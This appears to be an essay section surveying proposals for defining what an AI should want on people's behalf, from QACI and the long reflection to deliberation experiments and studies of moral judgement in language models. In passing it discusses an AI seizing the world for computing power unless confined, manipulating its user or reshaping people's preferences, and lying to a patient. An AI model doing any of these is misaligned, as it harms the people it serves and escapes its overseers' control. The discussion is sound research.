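An AI that could question its user directly might manipulate them into giving it an easy goal. Leake's design avoids this problem because the week is over before the AI starts, and the user writes every question after the first. One of Leake's characters objects that the design fixes the user's values at a single date. Another replies that a reasonable user would ask for people to be able to go on reflecting and settling their conflicts, not for everyone to watch the most popular television show of 2023. Most values could then change, but the user's ideas about how values may change would still be permanent.

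QACI supplies only a goal. Orthogonal considers it a separate task to build an AI that takes a formal goal as input and returns actions in pursuit of that goal. The plan also assumes that a program can describe our physics, and that nobody launches a dangerous AI during one of the counterfactual weeks.

The AI does not know the final score, so it makes its best guess at the highest-scoring action, outputs it and stops. The action might be a single computer command, which Leake expects would build and launch a better AI. She concedes that the first AI would not care about our world and would take it over to get more computing power if it could. Her plan therefore depends on confining the AI until it has finished. One reader objected that the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent to do anything useful, and that it would be safer to start with modest abilities and increase them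 gradually.

Designers must also choose whether to score actions or whole worlds. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano takes the value of a world to be how good he would judge it after idealised reflection. He is unsure whether an AI that maximises a score for actions would be a satisfactory alternative. Leake and Persson choose action scores because they see no clear benefit in requiring scores for worlds. But the choice affects what an outsider can check. If Cleo loses her observatory, a ranking of worlds would show which outcome the AI preferred to her keeping it, while a score for a computer command might not.

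### The long reflection

Actual people could also do the deliberating. In the *long reflection*, an idea associated with the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, humanity first makes itself reasonably safe from catastrophe, then spends a long time, perhaps centuries, discussing what to do with its resources before committing them irreversibly. Leake describes QACI as a way for its user to run a long reflection in simulation. The real version needs no model of anybody's brain, and people can speak for themselves. However, everyone has to avoid making irreversible commitments while the discussion lasts, including those who would gain most by starting early. Some institution would have to enforce this, and whoever controlled it might also influence the discussion.

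Taking time to deliberate would put only a tiny fraction of the most distant resources out of reach. A spacecraft that left today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16 billion light years away. Because the universe is expanding, each year of delay reduces that distance by about one light year. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the reachable volume shrinks by about 3 parts in 16 billion each year. A thousand years of deliberation would lose about 0.00002% of it. Even a very small improvement in how people used the rest would make up for that loss.

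Waiting is much worse for people alive now. About 60 million people die each year, and without great advances in medicine, nearly everyone alive today would die during a century of reflection. Ben might die of his lung disease before society decided whether he should have a clinic. So how much harm a delay does depends on whose wishes count, which is one of the questions the reflection is supposed to answer.

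One compromise is to satisfy urgent wishes immediately and postpone everything else, but this commits resources before the deliberation that was meant to guide how they are divided. Once Ben has his clinic, the remaining 8 units are too few for both Ana's garden and Cleo's observatory, so at least one of them must be disappointed, whatever the deliberation concludes. Building the clinic first may well be the right decision when a life is at stake.

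### Choosing a process requires knowing something about what you want

Each of these approaches requires someone to make choices before the deliberation can begin. For Christiano's first construction, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* lists choices such as whose brain the model should describe and at what age, what surroundings the person should have, and how long they should think. Any of these might greatly affect the result, and few people have strong intuitions about how many centuries of thinking is right. HCH requires similar choices about Hugh and how long each copy may think, and QACI requires them about the user and the week.

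Deciding whether the simulated person should feel hunger requires some idea of which feelings ought to influence a moral judgement. The blogger is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But sympathy for others depends partly on being able to suffer, so there is also a case for including it. Perhaps the simulated person should get hungry but make decisions only after eating. The choice matters especially for dividing resources, because someone with unlimited computing power lacks almost nothing while deciding what other people must go without.

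The essay *On the limits of idealized values* similarly concludes that none of your hypothetical selves can tell you what to value unless you choose to let them, though you can treat the results of different processes as authoritative to different degrees. If Ana's imagined self of a hundred years from now prefers a pond to a garden, Ana still has to decide whether that self is an authority on what she wants.

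One reply is that the process can correct its own starting point. A participant in *Formalizing value extrapolation* argued that the initial principles only have to be good enough for research to proceed and must allow fundamental correction later. Judging a method usually takes less knowledge than judging its results. You can tell that Ana will think better after a night's sleep than after a blow to the head without knowing what she will decide about the garden. But people can correct only the faults they can notice, and a simulated person with little sympathy might reflect for centuries without noticing the lack.

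The choice of process would also matter less if most reasonable processes led to the same answer. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers the possibility that deliberation would reach the best utility function, *U*, from many different starting points. The blogger thinks this too uncertain to stake the future on. If the process instead settles on a function *U*′ that only resembles *U*, an AI that pursues *U*′ single-mindedly may produce a very different world. Whether people's views converge when they deliberate is partly an empirical question.

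Supporters of indirect normativity value it partly because it leaves many questions open. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* liked Christiano's 2012 design because it is more agnostic about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. The blogger argues that the design is less neutral than this suggests, because it assumes consequentialism, the view that actions are right or wrong because of their outcomes. This is less of a problem in Christiano's version with a single number, because the simulated person could use the number to have the AI replace itself with an agent that follows moral rules. The choice of person is harder to undo, because nobody else's judgement counts unless that person allows it. The blogger would rather combine many people's views, as CEV does, partly because that is more democratic.

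The process is therefore only partly circular. Whoever sets it up needs opinions about what good thinking is and whose thinking counts, but doesn't need to know whether Ana would keep her garden. Using such a process is still better than choosing everyone's goals for them, provided the people affected can accept those opinions.

### Whether the simulated deliberators matter

Defining a person mathematically doesn't create one, just as someone can define the number of primes below some limit without counting them. But an AI might find that it can predict someone's conclusions most accurately by simulating that person in detail, and the simulated person may be conscious. Christiano's first construction might then involve someone who lives for centuries to answer a question. A tree of humans consulting copies might contain a billion people who each exist for a day. If those lives were bad, or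 if ending them were wrong, finding out what people want could do more harm than ignoring their wishes.

The simplest reply is that the AI can manage with rough guesses, just as we predict what our friends would say without creating conscious copies of them. Rough guesses work well for easy questions, such as whether the user would condemn torture. But the hard questions are why so much deliberation is needed, and they may require more detailed simulations. Nobody knows how detailed a simulation has to be before it contains someone who can suffer.

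Leake's original answer was that a properly designed AI would care about its own internal computations as well as the outside world, so its goal would cover the people it simulated. The AI in the later version, which produces one action and stops, lacks this protection because it cares about any world only through the score of its output. Even an AI that cared about its own computations would have to run some of its predictions before it knew how much the deliberators mattered.

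The original person could agree to the simulation in advance. Such consent might justify putting oneself through a difficult week, but it is a weaker justification when a copy wakes up in a situation the original will never face. Leake's objection to consenting for a later self applies to copies too. Christiano's deliberators could at least make their surroundings comfortable, although Hugh's copies would have only a day in them.

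Being simulated may also change what the deliberators conclude. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano remarked that if he discovered he was in a clearly hypothetical situation, his views about the moral relevance of people in hypotheticals would change. Presumably he would take such people more seriously. When the characters in Leake's dialogue learn that they are fictional, one of them argues instead that their own world's future barely matters, because their writer's world is more real, and that they should keep helping. Deliberators with Christiano's reaction might set aside part of the budget for simulated people, while those who agreed with Leake's character would leave nearly all of it to Ana, Ben and Cleo.

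If the deliberators do count, they also have a claim on resources. Letting a billion copies of Hugh live on after their day's work could take more resources than satisfying all the wishes they were asked to consider. Storing the copies would take much less than keeping them running, and would let people decide later whether to revive them.

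## Views that stay close to the preferences people already have

An AI could work from the preferences a person has today, correcting factual mistakes and resolving contradictions but changing as little else as possible. It would then never consult a simulated, wiser version of that person, so questions about what it owes to simulated deliberators wouldn't arise.

One argument for staying close to people's existing preferences is that idealised preferences can drift. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this argument in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). Suppose someone revises her values until she approves of them by their own standards, and we treat the result as what she truly wants. Her final values can pass this test however far they are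 from her original ones. She might approve of each of a hundred small revisions and end up with values that would have horrified her at the start. Armstrong therefore wants a result that is consistent and fairly close to the person's actual preferences.

Another argument is that whoever designs the reflection partly controls its outcome, since, as Armstrong notes, people can come to prefer different things depending on the order in which they receive information. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to help people flourish, but they distinguish guidance that a person has authorised from goals that others define or enforce on the person's behalf. If someone wouldn't recognise an extrapolated wish as their own, it is hard to argue that they authorised anyone to act on it.

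### Armstrong's partial preferences

Armstrong locates preferences in the small mental models that people use to compare outcomes. Someone planning a trip to the cinema may imagine going alone or with a friend, and judge that going with the friend is better. The model contains a film and a friend, and leaves out almost everything else. Armstrong calls the judgement a *partial preference*, because it covers only a little of what the person cares about and applies only within that model. He trusts these judgements more than what people say or do, since people may lie or make mistakes.

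An AI would collect a person's partial preferences by working out how they would answer short hypothetical questions. The questions are short because long ones can lead people to form preferences they didn't have before. The AI would weight each preference by how strongly the person holds it, group similar preferences, extend them to situations the person hasn't considered, and combine them into one utility function.

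By default, the AI adds up preferences about the world. Armstrong thinks preferences about what kind of person to be are more fragile, so the AI combines those in a way that is close to taking the lowest score. Suppose a woman wants to be a loyal friend and a brave climber. One future scores 9 for friendship and 1 for courage, and another scores 5 and 4. The first has the higher total, 10 to 9, but the second has the higher minimum, 4 to 1. Choosing by the lowest score therefore keeps her from losing almost all her courage for the sake of friendship.

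*Meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences, can then raise or lower the weights. Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* illustrates this with a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot dislikes seeing objects move along a conveyor belt, but it has no preference between a blue egg on the belt and one anywhere else, so the procedure gives both categories the same average value. As a result, an egg at the start of the belt gets a positive value, which makes little sense. But the robot also has a meta-preference that only preferences involving the bins should matter. This is strong enough to cancel its preferences about the belt, which removes the odd result.

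Armstrong aims for an adequate utility function rather than an ideal one. He thinks many versions of the procedure should be acceptable, and that if a small change to it led to disaster, something would be wrong with the whole approach.

### A wall around Ana's garden

Suppose Ana has two conflicting partial preferences about her garden. When she imagines reading there, she prefers a high wall to an open garden, with a weight of 5, because she wants privacy. When she imagines her neighbours walking past, she prefers an open garden, with a weight of 4, because she likes company. If the AI uses these weights as they are, it ranks the wall above the open garden, by 5 to 4.

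Ana also wishes she were less wary of people. If this meta-preference lowers the weight on privacy by 2, the open garden wins by 4 to 3. The AI changes its answer without having to work out what a wiser Ana would want, because Ana already wishes to be less wary. A compromise may be better still. A low hedge that gave her 70% of both the privacy and the company would score 0.7 × 3 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.9. If the hedge also reduced the materials for her garden from 6 units to 4, the three projects would need 13 units instead of 15 and would be only 1 unit over budget.

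The result depends heavily on the weights. If the meta-preference had lowered the weight on privacy by only half a unit, the wall would still have beaten the open garden. Ana's answers may also vary with the wording of the question. In the toy model, the robot can prefer to give steady answers more weight than erratic ones, and the procedure then subtracts from each weight a measure of how much the answers vary. But this doesn't correct errors that are the same every time. One reader of the toy model pointed out that people have trouble using a scale consistently when some things matter vastly more than others, and don't notice the problem. Ana might give privacy a 5 and staying alive a 10, although staying alive matters to her at least a thousand times as much.

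Extending partial preferences to new situations is harder still. Someone may value joy in other beings but have no idea how to tell whether a digital mind feels it. Armstrong partly recommends caution. When objects that look like neither eggs nor cubes start to arrive, a cautious version of the toy robot may press a button to keep them out.

Staying close to people's present preferences also preserves the faults in those preferences. Armstrong doesn't think a combined preference can be intrinsically wrong if it reflects the preferences that went into it. A persecutor's cruelty would therefore survive unless it depended on a false belief or conflicted with something else he wanted.

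A defender of extrapolation can add that the method sometimes overrides the preferences it is supposed to respect. Many people want to be persuaded by good arguments, including long ones. Armstrong is reluctant to give this wish full weight, because many incompatible theories can sound convincing, but the wish is as much a meta-preference as Ana's wish to be less wary. The method also has little information to use when someone has no relevant preference yet, as in Sobel's pineapple example. A short question can't reveal a desire the person doesn't have, so the AI would have to rely on a general wish to try new things.

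### Kosoy's definition and the limits of behaviour

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, defines a person's true values as those relative to which the person seems most like a rational agent. This also avoids consulting a wiser self. An AI would consider many possible utility functions and check how well the person's behaviour serves each one. Suppose Ben avoids smoke, follows his doctor's advice and switches from the sanatorium to the clinic once he learns the facts. This behaviour serves a desire for healthy lungs far better than a desire for diseased ones, so the AI concludes that he wants to be healthy. Kosoy proposes that an AI use values defined this way to bargain on people's behalf.

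In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) found a serious obstacle to inferring values from behaviour. They model a person as a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner *p*, which turns *R* into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The behaviour is a policy *π*, a rule that gives the person's action in each situation, so *p*(*R*) = *π*. They assume the AI already knows *π* completely, so watching the person for longer can't help.

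Even so, many combinations of *p* and *R* produce the same *π*. The sensible account of Ben is that he wants to be healthy and was wrong about mountain air. But he might instead want nothing and have a planner that produces his behaviour whatever his reward function is. Or he might be perfectly rational, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else. Telling him the facts and watching him change his mind doesn't rule out this last possibility, because the reward function can give 1 both to choosing the sanatorium while he is ignorant and to choosing the clinic once he is informed.

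When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Suppose the shortest program that describes Ben's behaviour is 1,000 bits long. Any account of him that includes *p* and *R* can't be much shorter than that, because applying *p* to *R* gives his behaviour. The strange accounts, such as "reward whatever this program does", might add only 10 bits, so they are among the simplest possible.

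We also can't use simplicity to distinguish the sensible account from one that negates both the planner and the reward function. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Applying −*p* to −*R* then gives *p*(*R*), which is *π* again. The negated account needs only a few extra bits, and it implies that Ben wants the opposite of everything he seems to want.

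Armstrong and Mindermann proved these results for programming languages in which such basic operations are short. They also argued, but did not prove, that the sensible account is more complicated than the strange ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values would have to quantify biases like this. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and people sometimes change theirs after hearing an argument, so the account contains information about whoever is judging. If the sensible account took 1,200 bits, an AI that halved an account's probability for each extra bit would assign a 1,010-bit account 2¹⁹⁰ times the sensible account's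 probability.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up, compares this with two physical theories that always make the same predictions. No data can change their relative probability, but physicists don't need to know which is right, because either works equally well for prediction. The difference does matter for an AI that acts on Ben's preferences, because it would cure him on one account and try to keep him ill on the mirror image.

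The implications for Kosoy's definition depend on how we measure rationality. A reward function that gives the highest reward to whatever Ben does makes him look perfectly rational. If looking rational is the only criterion, his true value is to do whatever he does, and he never makes mistakes.

The definition can avoid this by also penalising complicated values. For example, an AI could estimate how rare it is for a randomly generated program to serve a utility function as well as Ben does, then subtract the length of the utility function. Suppose "healthy lungs" takes 200 bits to define, and only one program in 2⁵⁰⁰ does as well as Ben at keeping his lungs healthy, so the score is 500 − 200 = 300. The reward function that rewards everything he does takes about 1,000 bits, and roughly one program in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ serves it as well as he does, so its score is about 0. "Diseased lungs" also takes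 about 200 bits, but almost any program would serve it as well as Ben does, so its score is about −200.

This version gives the sensible answer because it assumes that people are much better than chance at getting what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because observation alone cannot establish them. The assumption is plausible for Ben but less so for the addict in Harsanyi's example. If he is skilful at obtaining his drug and fails whenever he tries to quit, his behaviour may look most rational if we assume he wants the drug.

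People judge each other's preferences every day, and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions. They hoped that a few minimal ones would allow an AI to learn the rest from data. They mention a promising attempt that first treats people as rational apart from random errors, then adjusts the planner to fit their behaviour. Armstrong's method of partial preferences instead assumes that the judgements in people's mental models are their preferences. The proof doesn't apply directly to this method, because it looks at how people think as well as how they behave, but someone still has to decide that these judgements are what matters.

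The result is also a problem for some kinds of extrapolation, because an AI that can't separate Ben's values from his errors can't work out what he would want without the errors. Christiano's and Leake's proposals largely avoid this problem. They only require the AI to predict what a person would write after reflecting, including any errors the person hasn't noticed.

### Replacing preferences as the target

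In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should meet normative standards suited to its social role, rather than aim to satisfy preferences, whether actual or idealised. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. We already judge people in positions of trust this way. An executor dividing an estate, for example, should be impartial and follow the will, however much one of the heirs wants the house. Ana, Ben and Cleo could similarly agree on standards for whoever divides their materials.

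A defender of extrapolation can reply that ignorant people may agree on bad standards. If Ben negotiates while he still believes in mountain air, he may insist on a standard that protects the sanatorium. Asking what standards he would accept if he knew the facts would help, but that is a form of extrapolation. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, raise the related worry that people with harmful values could write them into the standards. These objections are less serious for an ordinary AI assistant, whose role people understand fairly well, than for a benefactor with power over everyone, a role nobody has experience with.

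Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that preferences leave out people's reasons. Someone who puts her career before her relationships has the same preference whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Theorists who try to exclude distorted preferences, such as those formed under addiction or without full information, have to bring in other ideas about what is good for people, because the preferences themselves don't determine what counts as a distortion or as full information. Edelman and colleagues instead favour "thick" models of value, which represent why people care about something and how it relates to their other values and to shared norms.

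One such approach uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Because people might answer with slogans such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice", the interviewer asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, for example whether it is kind or supportive. People who disagree about abortion may agree on many of these considerations.

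Knowing people's reasons can also save resources. If Cleo wants an observatory to show children the night sky, a rooftop telescope that needs 2 units might serve her just as well. All three projects would then fit exactly, at 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 units.

The best reply is that Edelman and colleagues rely on idealisation too. To distinguish real changes in someone's values from manipulation, they describe the real ones as changes the person would endorse on reflection. A defender of extrapolation can also accept most of their proposal, since knowing why Cleo wants an observatory now makes it easier to predict what she would want on reflection. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) add the practical criticism that the proposal describes what good representations of value would look like but not how to train an AI to use them.

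### A floor under extrapolated wishes

Kazeev and Phan would limit even what people want on reflection. They propose that AI should aim to be competent while meeting minimum standards of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and should adapt to people's differing values only within those standards. They point out that many existing preferences are harmful. For example, about 30% of adults worldwide believe that physical punishment is necessary to bring up a child properly. Such preferences are a good reason not to copy people's present views, but they are no objection to CEV, which would extrapolate beyond those views.

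They object that CEV has no limits except what people would want. Patients are more likely to keep taking a treatment if they are confident that it works. If extrapolated humanity approved of lying to patients for this reason, an AI that followed CEV might tell Ben that his cure was certain when it wasn't. The floor would forbid the lie even if everyone would approve of it on reflection.

A defender of extrapolation can ask what justifies the floor. Kazeev and Phan describe it as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. If that reflection justifies the floor, it is unclear why better reflection could not revise it. Kazeev and Phan also argue that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal. That is a strong reason for an AI to be honest in general, but it doesn't show that every lie is wrong.

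The floor is easier to defend as a precaution. People can already test whether an AI's statements are accurate, but nobody can yet check what humanity would want on reflection. Someone who favours extrapolation in principle could therefore accept the floor until extrapolation becomes reliable. The floor would leave most questions about scarce resources open, since an honest, competent and lawful AI could build any two of the three projects.

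### Preferences formed in interaction

Kanwal and Tran argue that people have no fixed set of preferences for an AI to satisfy, because they form their preferences partly by interacting with it. Even the wording of a question can affect what people want. They are more likely to favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the two descriptions are equivalent. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing what people saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed.

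An AI could exploit this to end a shortage. Instead of finding materials for Cleo's observatory, it could gradually interest her in something that needs fewer. Kanwal and Tran therefore treat people's preferences as part of the world that the AI's actions change, and propose limits on those changes. One limit applies to the gap between the preferences someone is likely to develop under the AI's influence and those they would develop under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. It caps both the gap at any time and the total of the gaps over time. Suppose Cleo's interest in astronomy would stay at 8 out of 10 without the AI's influence, but fall to 7, 6 and 5 over three months with it. The gaps of 1, 2 and 3 add up to 6, so a cap of 4 on the total would rule out this influence.

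They propose four other constraints. An AI should avoid setting people's short-term wants against their deeper commitments, and avoid making their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what people want, it should keep their options open. People should also endorse what happened when they look back on it.

That last constraint is flawed because the AI has helped shape the person who looks back. If it manipulates Cleo thoroughly enough, she will approve of the manipulation. The cap on influence reduces this danger but also restricts good influence. The preferences an addict would have without the AI's help are a poor baseline, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that such cases may require intervention and that someone has to decide which changes are improvements. An earlier proposal they discuss was meant to avoid this decision by requiring an AI's conduct to be at least as good as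 inaction according to every set of preferences the person might have. They expect such an AI would often do nothing.

Under extrapolation, a change in Cleo's preferences is an improvement when it brings them closer to what she would want if she knew more and thought better. This is the strongest reply to Kanwal and Tran, because it doesn't depend on the approval of someone the AI has already manipulated. But if people form preferences through interaction, a simulated Cleo will also form hers through the books she reads and the people she argues with. She might still want an observatory after one simulation and prefer a concert hall after another, and a defender of extrapolation would need a reason to follow one rather than the other.

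## Whether deliberation leads to one answer

If Cleo would want different things after different courses of reflection, "what Cleo would want on reflection" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a course. Whether different people would come to want the same things is a separate question, because reflection might lead each of Ana, Ben and Cleo to a single set of wishes, whichever course they took, and those sets might still differ from person to person.

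Even if everyone would arrive at the same preferences however they deliberated, people might reject those preferences now. For example, a film might be so absorbing that anyone who saw it would want only to see it again. If full information included having seen the film, deliberation would lead everyone to that preference, but hardly anyone who hadn't seen it would accept the preference as their own.

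### One person and several routes

The order in which someone learns things can affect what they end up preferring, even if they eventually learn all of them. For example, Ana's attitude to her garden might start at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (open to the street) to 1 (behind a high wall). A novel in praise of solitude moves her halfway from wherever she is to 1, and a summer among friendly neighbours moves her halfway to 0. If she reads the novel first, she goes to 0.75 and then to 0.375, and favours the open garden. If the summer comes first, she goes to 0.25 and then to 0.625, and favours the wall.

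If she keeps repeating both experiences, what she wants ends up swinging between ⅓ and ⅔, depending on which experience she had last. The order would stop mattering if she gave every experience equal weight, however long ago it happened, but that is a further assumption about how she ought to think.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a person's present values may not determine which route is right. He contrasts people with a robot that has a line of code giving it the goal of making paperclips. Engineers can make the robot cleverer or better informed and check that this line hasn't changed. A person has no such line, only a tangle of desires, beliefs and habits that idealising is meant to turn into definite values. On this view, her values are whatever the procedure produces, so nobody can test the procedure by checking that it preserves them.

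In one of his examples, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She might call the book brainwashing before reading it, but would afterwards think it had shown her the truth. Whether she "truly" values other people depends on whether her idealisation includes reading the book.

Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants a world of tiny mirrors bouncing light in intricate patterns. This self can't explain the appeal to him, but warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith wonders whether this self has seen something precious or its thinking has gone wrong, and whether there is a fact of the matter.

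He considers several ways to identify the right procedure. One is to require full information, but if facts alone can't tell you what to want for its own sake, knowing all of them won't settle a conflict between your desires. Another is to use whatever procedure you favour now. But you may be torn between several, or favour one that would lock in your ignorance, and this standard gives you no way to find out that you chose badly. A third is to use the procedure you would favour once idealised, which is circular. It is also too easy to satisfy, because anyone who can brainwash you into loving paperclips can probably also make you grateful for it.

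Carlsmith still accepts that people can be wrong about how to get what they already value, and that they can consult their imagined selves as advisers without having to obey them. These advisers may also agree on a lot. Carlsmith thinks none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want to spend his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him. Where they disagree, he thinks that deciding which of them to trust partly shapes who he becomes, as well as helping him find out who he already is.

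If Carlsmith is right, nothing guarantees a single answer, but deliberation might still bring people close to one in practice.

### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They read balanced briefings, questioned experts who disagreed with each other, and talked in moderated groups of about 13, which weren't asked to reach a consensus. Before and after the event, they scored 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 in confidential questionnaires. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) compared them with a control group of 844 people who answered essentially the same questions but didn't attend.

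Discussion brought Republicans and Democrats closer mainly on proposals where they had started far apart. They began extremely polarised on 26 of the proposals, with majorities on opposite sides and at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. The parties' average scores moved closer on 22 of these, and Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of the changes as statistically significant. The control group's views barely changed, so the shift wasn't just extreme answers drifting towards the middle when people answer twice. On the other 21 proposals, the parties moved significantly closer on only 5.

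Even there, the parties stayed well apart. The published scores for the 26 polarised proposals imply an average gap between them of about 3.9 points before the weekend and 3.0 after it. For example, average support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 7.05 to 4.72 among Republicans and from 3.30 to 2.39 among Democrats, which narrowed the gap from 3.75 to 2.33. On a proposed Green New Deal, the gap grew slightly, from 4.59 to 4.98.

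Many of the changes didn't last. According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a teaching page about the experiment, participants ultimately went back to their old views. Fishkin and colleagues report that some effects faded, but that more than a year later the two groups still differed dramatically in how they intended to vote. It is hard to say which of a participant's views were the considered ones. On the Sunday, the arguments on both sides were fresh in their minds. Months later they had had longer to think, but were back with their usual company and news.

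### An AI mediator

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a quicker method in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In groups of about five, participants privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted statements meant to win the whole group's support, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The participants ranked the resulting statements, criticised the winner, and then ranked revised versions. Each question took about 15 minutes.

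When a human mediator also wrote a statement, participants preferred the AI's 56% of the time. Agreement within groups also rose by about eight points on average. Tessler and colleagues measured it as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions, so the mediation seems to have helped people agree. The mediator may not have needed to be an AI, because people also seemed to converge when they preferred the human's statement.

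When five people converge, they may just be settling on what most of them thought at the start, and opinion did tend to shift towards the initial majority. A better test is whether separate groups move in the same direction. Tessler and colleagues therefore had a representative sample of 200 people discuss the same nine questions in small groups, over three weekly one-hour sessions. They found some evidence that the groups moved in the same direction on five of the nine. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit didn't move at all. Groups can also move in the same direction without yet reaching agreement, as on asylum, where about half the participants still didn't support easier entry.

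People can endorse a group statement without wanting what it recommends. A follow-up by Tessler and colleagues, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), uses "common ground" to mean propositions that participants accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. The objection also affects what we can conclude about convergence from the experiment, because a machine designed to find agreement may find more of it than people would reach by themselves.

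*Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate for people, who have limited time to read and write. This would allow much longer discussions, but agreement among the representatives is evidence of what the people would agree on only if the representatives revise their positions as the people would.

Both experiments were very far from the conditions that theorists of idealised preferences have in mind. Tessler and colleagues gave each question a quarter of an hour. Their AI didn't check facts, and their participants heard no experts. Nobody in either experiment became more intelligent, lived another life to see what it was like, or had decades to work out what kind of person to be. The experiments are good evidence that people's views can move closer together within hours, but we can't infer from them where those views would settle or whether they would later diverge again.

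### Whether people reflect or compete for status

The voters in Dallas went home to friends who often shared their politics, which may be one reason their old views returned. Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, worries that most moral thinking depends on approval from other people. Dai thinks that few people besides moral philosophers and AI researchers suspect they are confused about morality and want to reason their way out, though many of those researchers picture people in general this way. Drawing on Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, Dai suggests that most people adopt the moral views that earn respect in their group, and sincerely experience them as facts.

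If so, giving people more time and intelligence might mainly make them better at winning approval, and Dai asks what will happen when everyone has an AI adviser to help them win it. If groups reward different views, thinking harder could also move the groups further apart. Part of Dai is more afraid of many futures in which AI does what people want than of one in which AI wipes out life.

Kosoy, who defines a person's true values without appealing to a wiser version of that person, replied that philosophers compete for status too, but their group awards it for different things. She thinks people's real values are largely genetic and fixed, and that status games only determine which values they profess. On her view, people's values differ less than their moral arguments suggest, so an AI that went by their real values would find more room for compromise. Dai asked what reason there was to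 believe this.

The Dallas experiment is some evidence against the simplest version of Dai's worry, because participants gave their answers confidentially and still changed their minds. But a weekend among strangers may just have given them a different audience, whose influence faded once they left.

### Sending the same mind down different routes

Language models are a useful, if imperfect, way to test whether the order of deliberation affects the conclusions people reach. Researchers can do something like repeating a model's deliberation from the same starting point with the sessions in a different order, which is impossible with a human voter.

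In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had three models debate 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose the dilemmas that most divided human commenters. In one format, two models answered at the same time, read each other's reasons and answered again, for up to four rounds. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 0.6% to 3.1% of dilemmas, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28% to 41%. Depending on the pair, the models failed to agree on 9% to 17% of the dilemmas. When the models spoke in turn instead, GPT-4.1 conformed much more, and its verdicts depended strongly on the order of speakers.

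Smaller changes can also alter a model's verdict. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) collected 129,156 verdicts from four models on many versions of similar dilemmas. For 37.9% of the dilemmas, superficial changes made no difference, but telling the story from another point of view changed the verdict. Most of the unstable cases were morally ambiguous to begin with. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), inducing an emotion reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgements, with smaller effects in more capable models.

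*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites evidence that the order of scenarios and the wording of questions affect human moral judgements too, and treats it as unsettled whether the effects are larger in models. But *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged two versions of the trolley problem, about sacrificing one person to save several, and then read an AI's counterarguments. How far they changed their judgements did not depend systematically on which version came first.

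Training can make a model's conclusions depend less on the route of its deliberation without making them better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training a model on its own moral arguments reduced how often it changed its verdict when the options were reversed, from 14.3% to 6.6% of ambiguous cases. But when the model heard a conflict from each side in turn, it still agreed with whichever side was telling the story about as often as before (44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% before training). An AI that extrapolated Cleo's wishes could likewise give the same answer every time because it kept the same bias.

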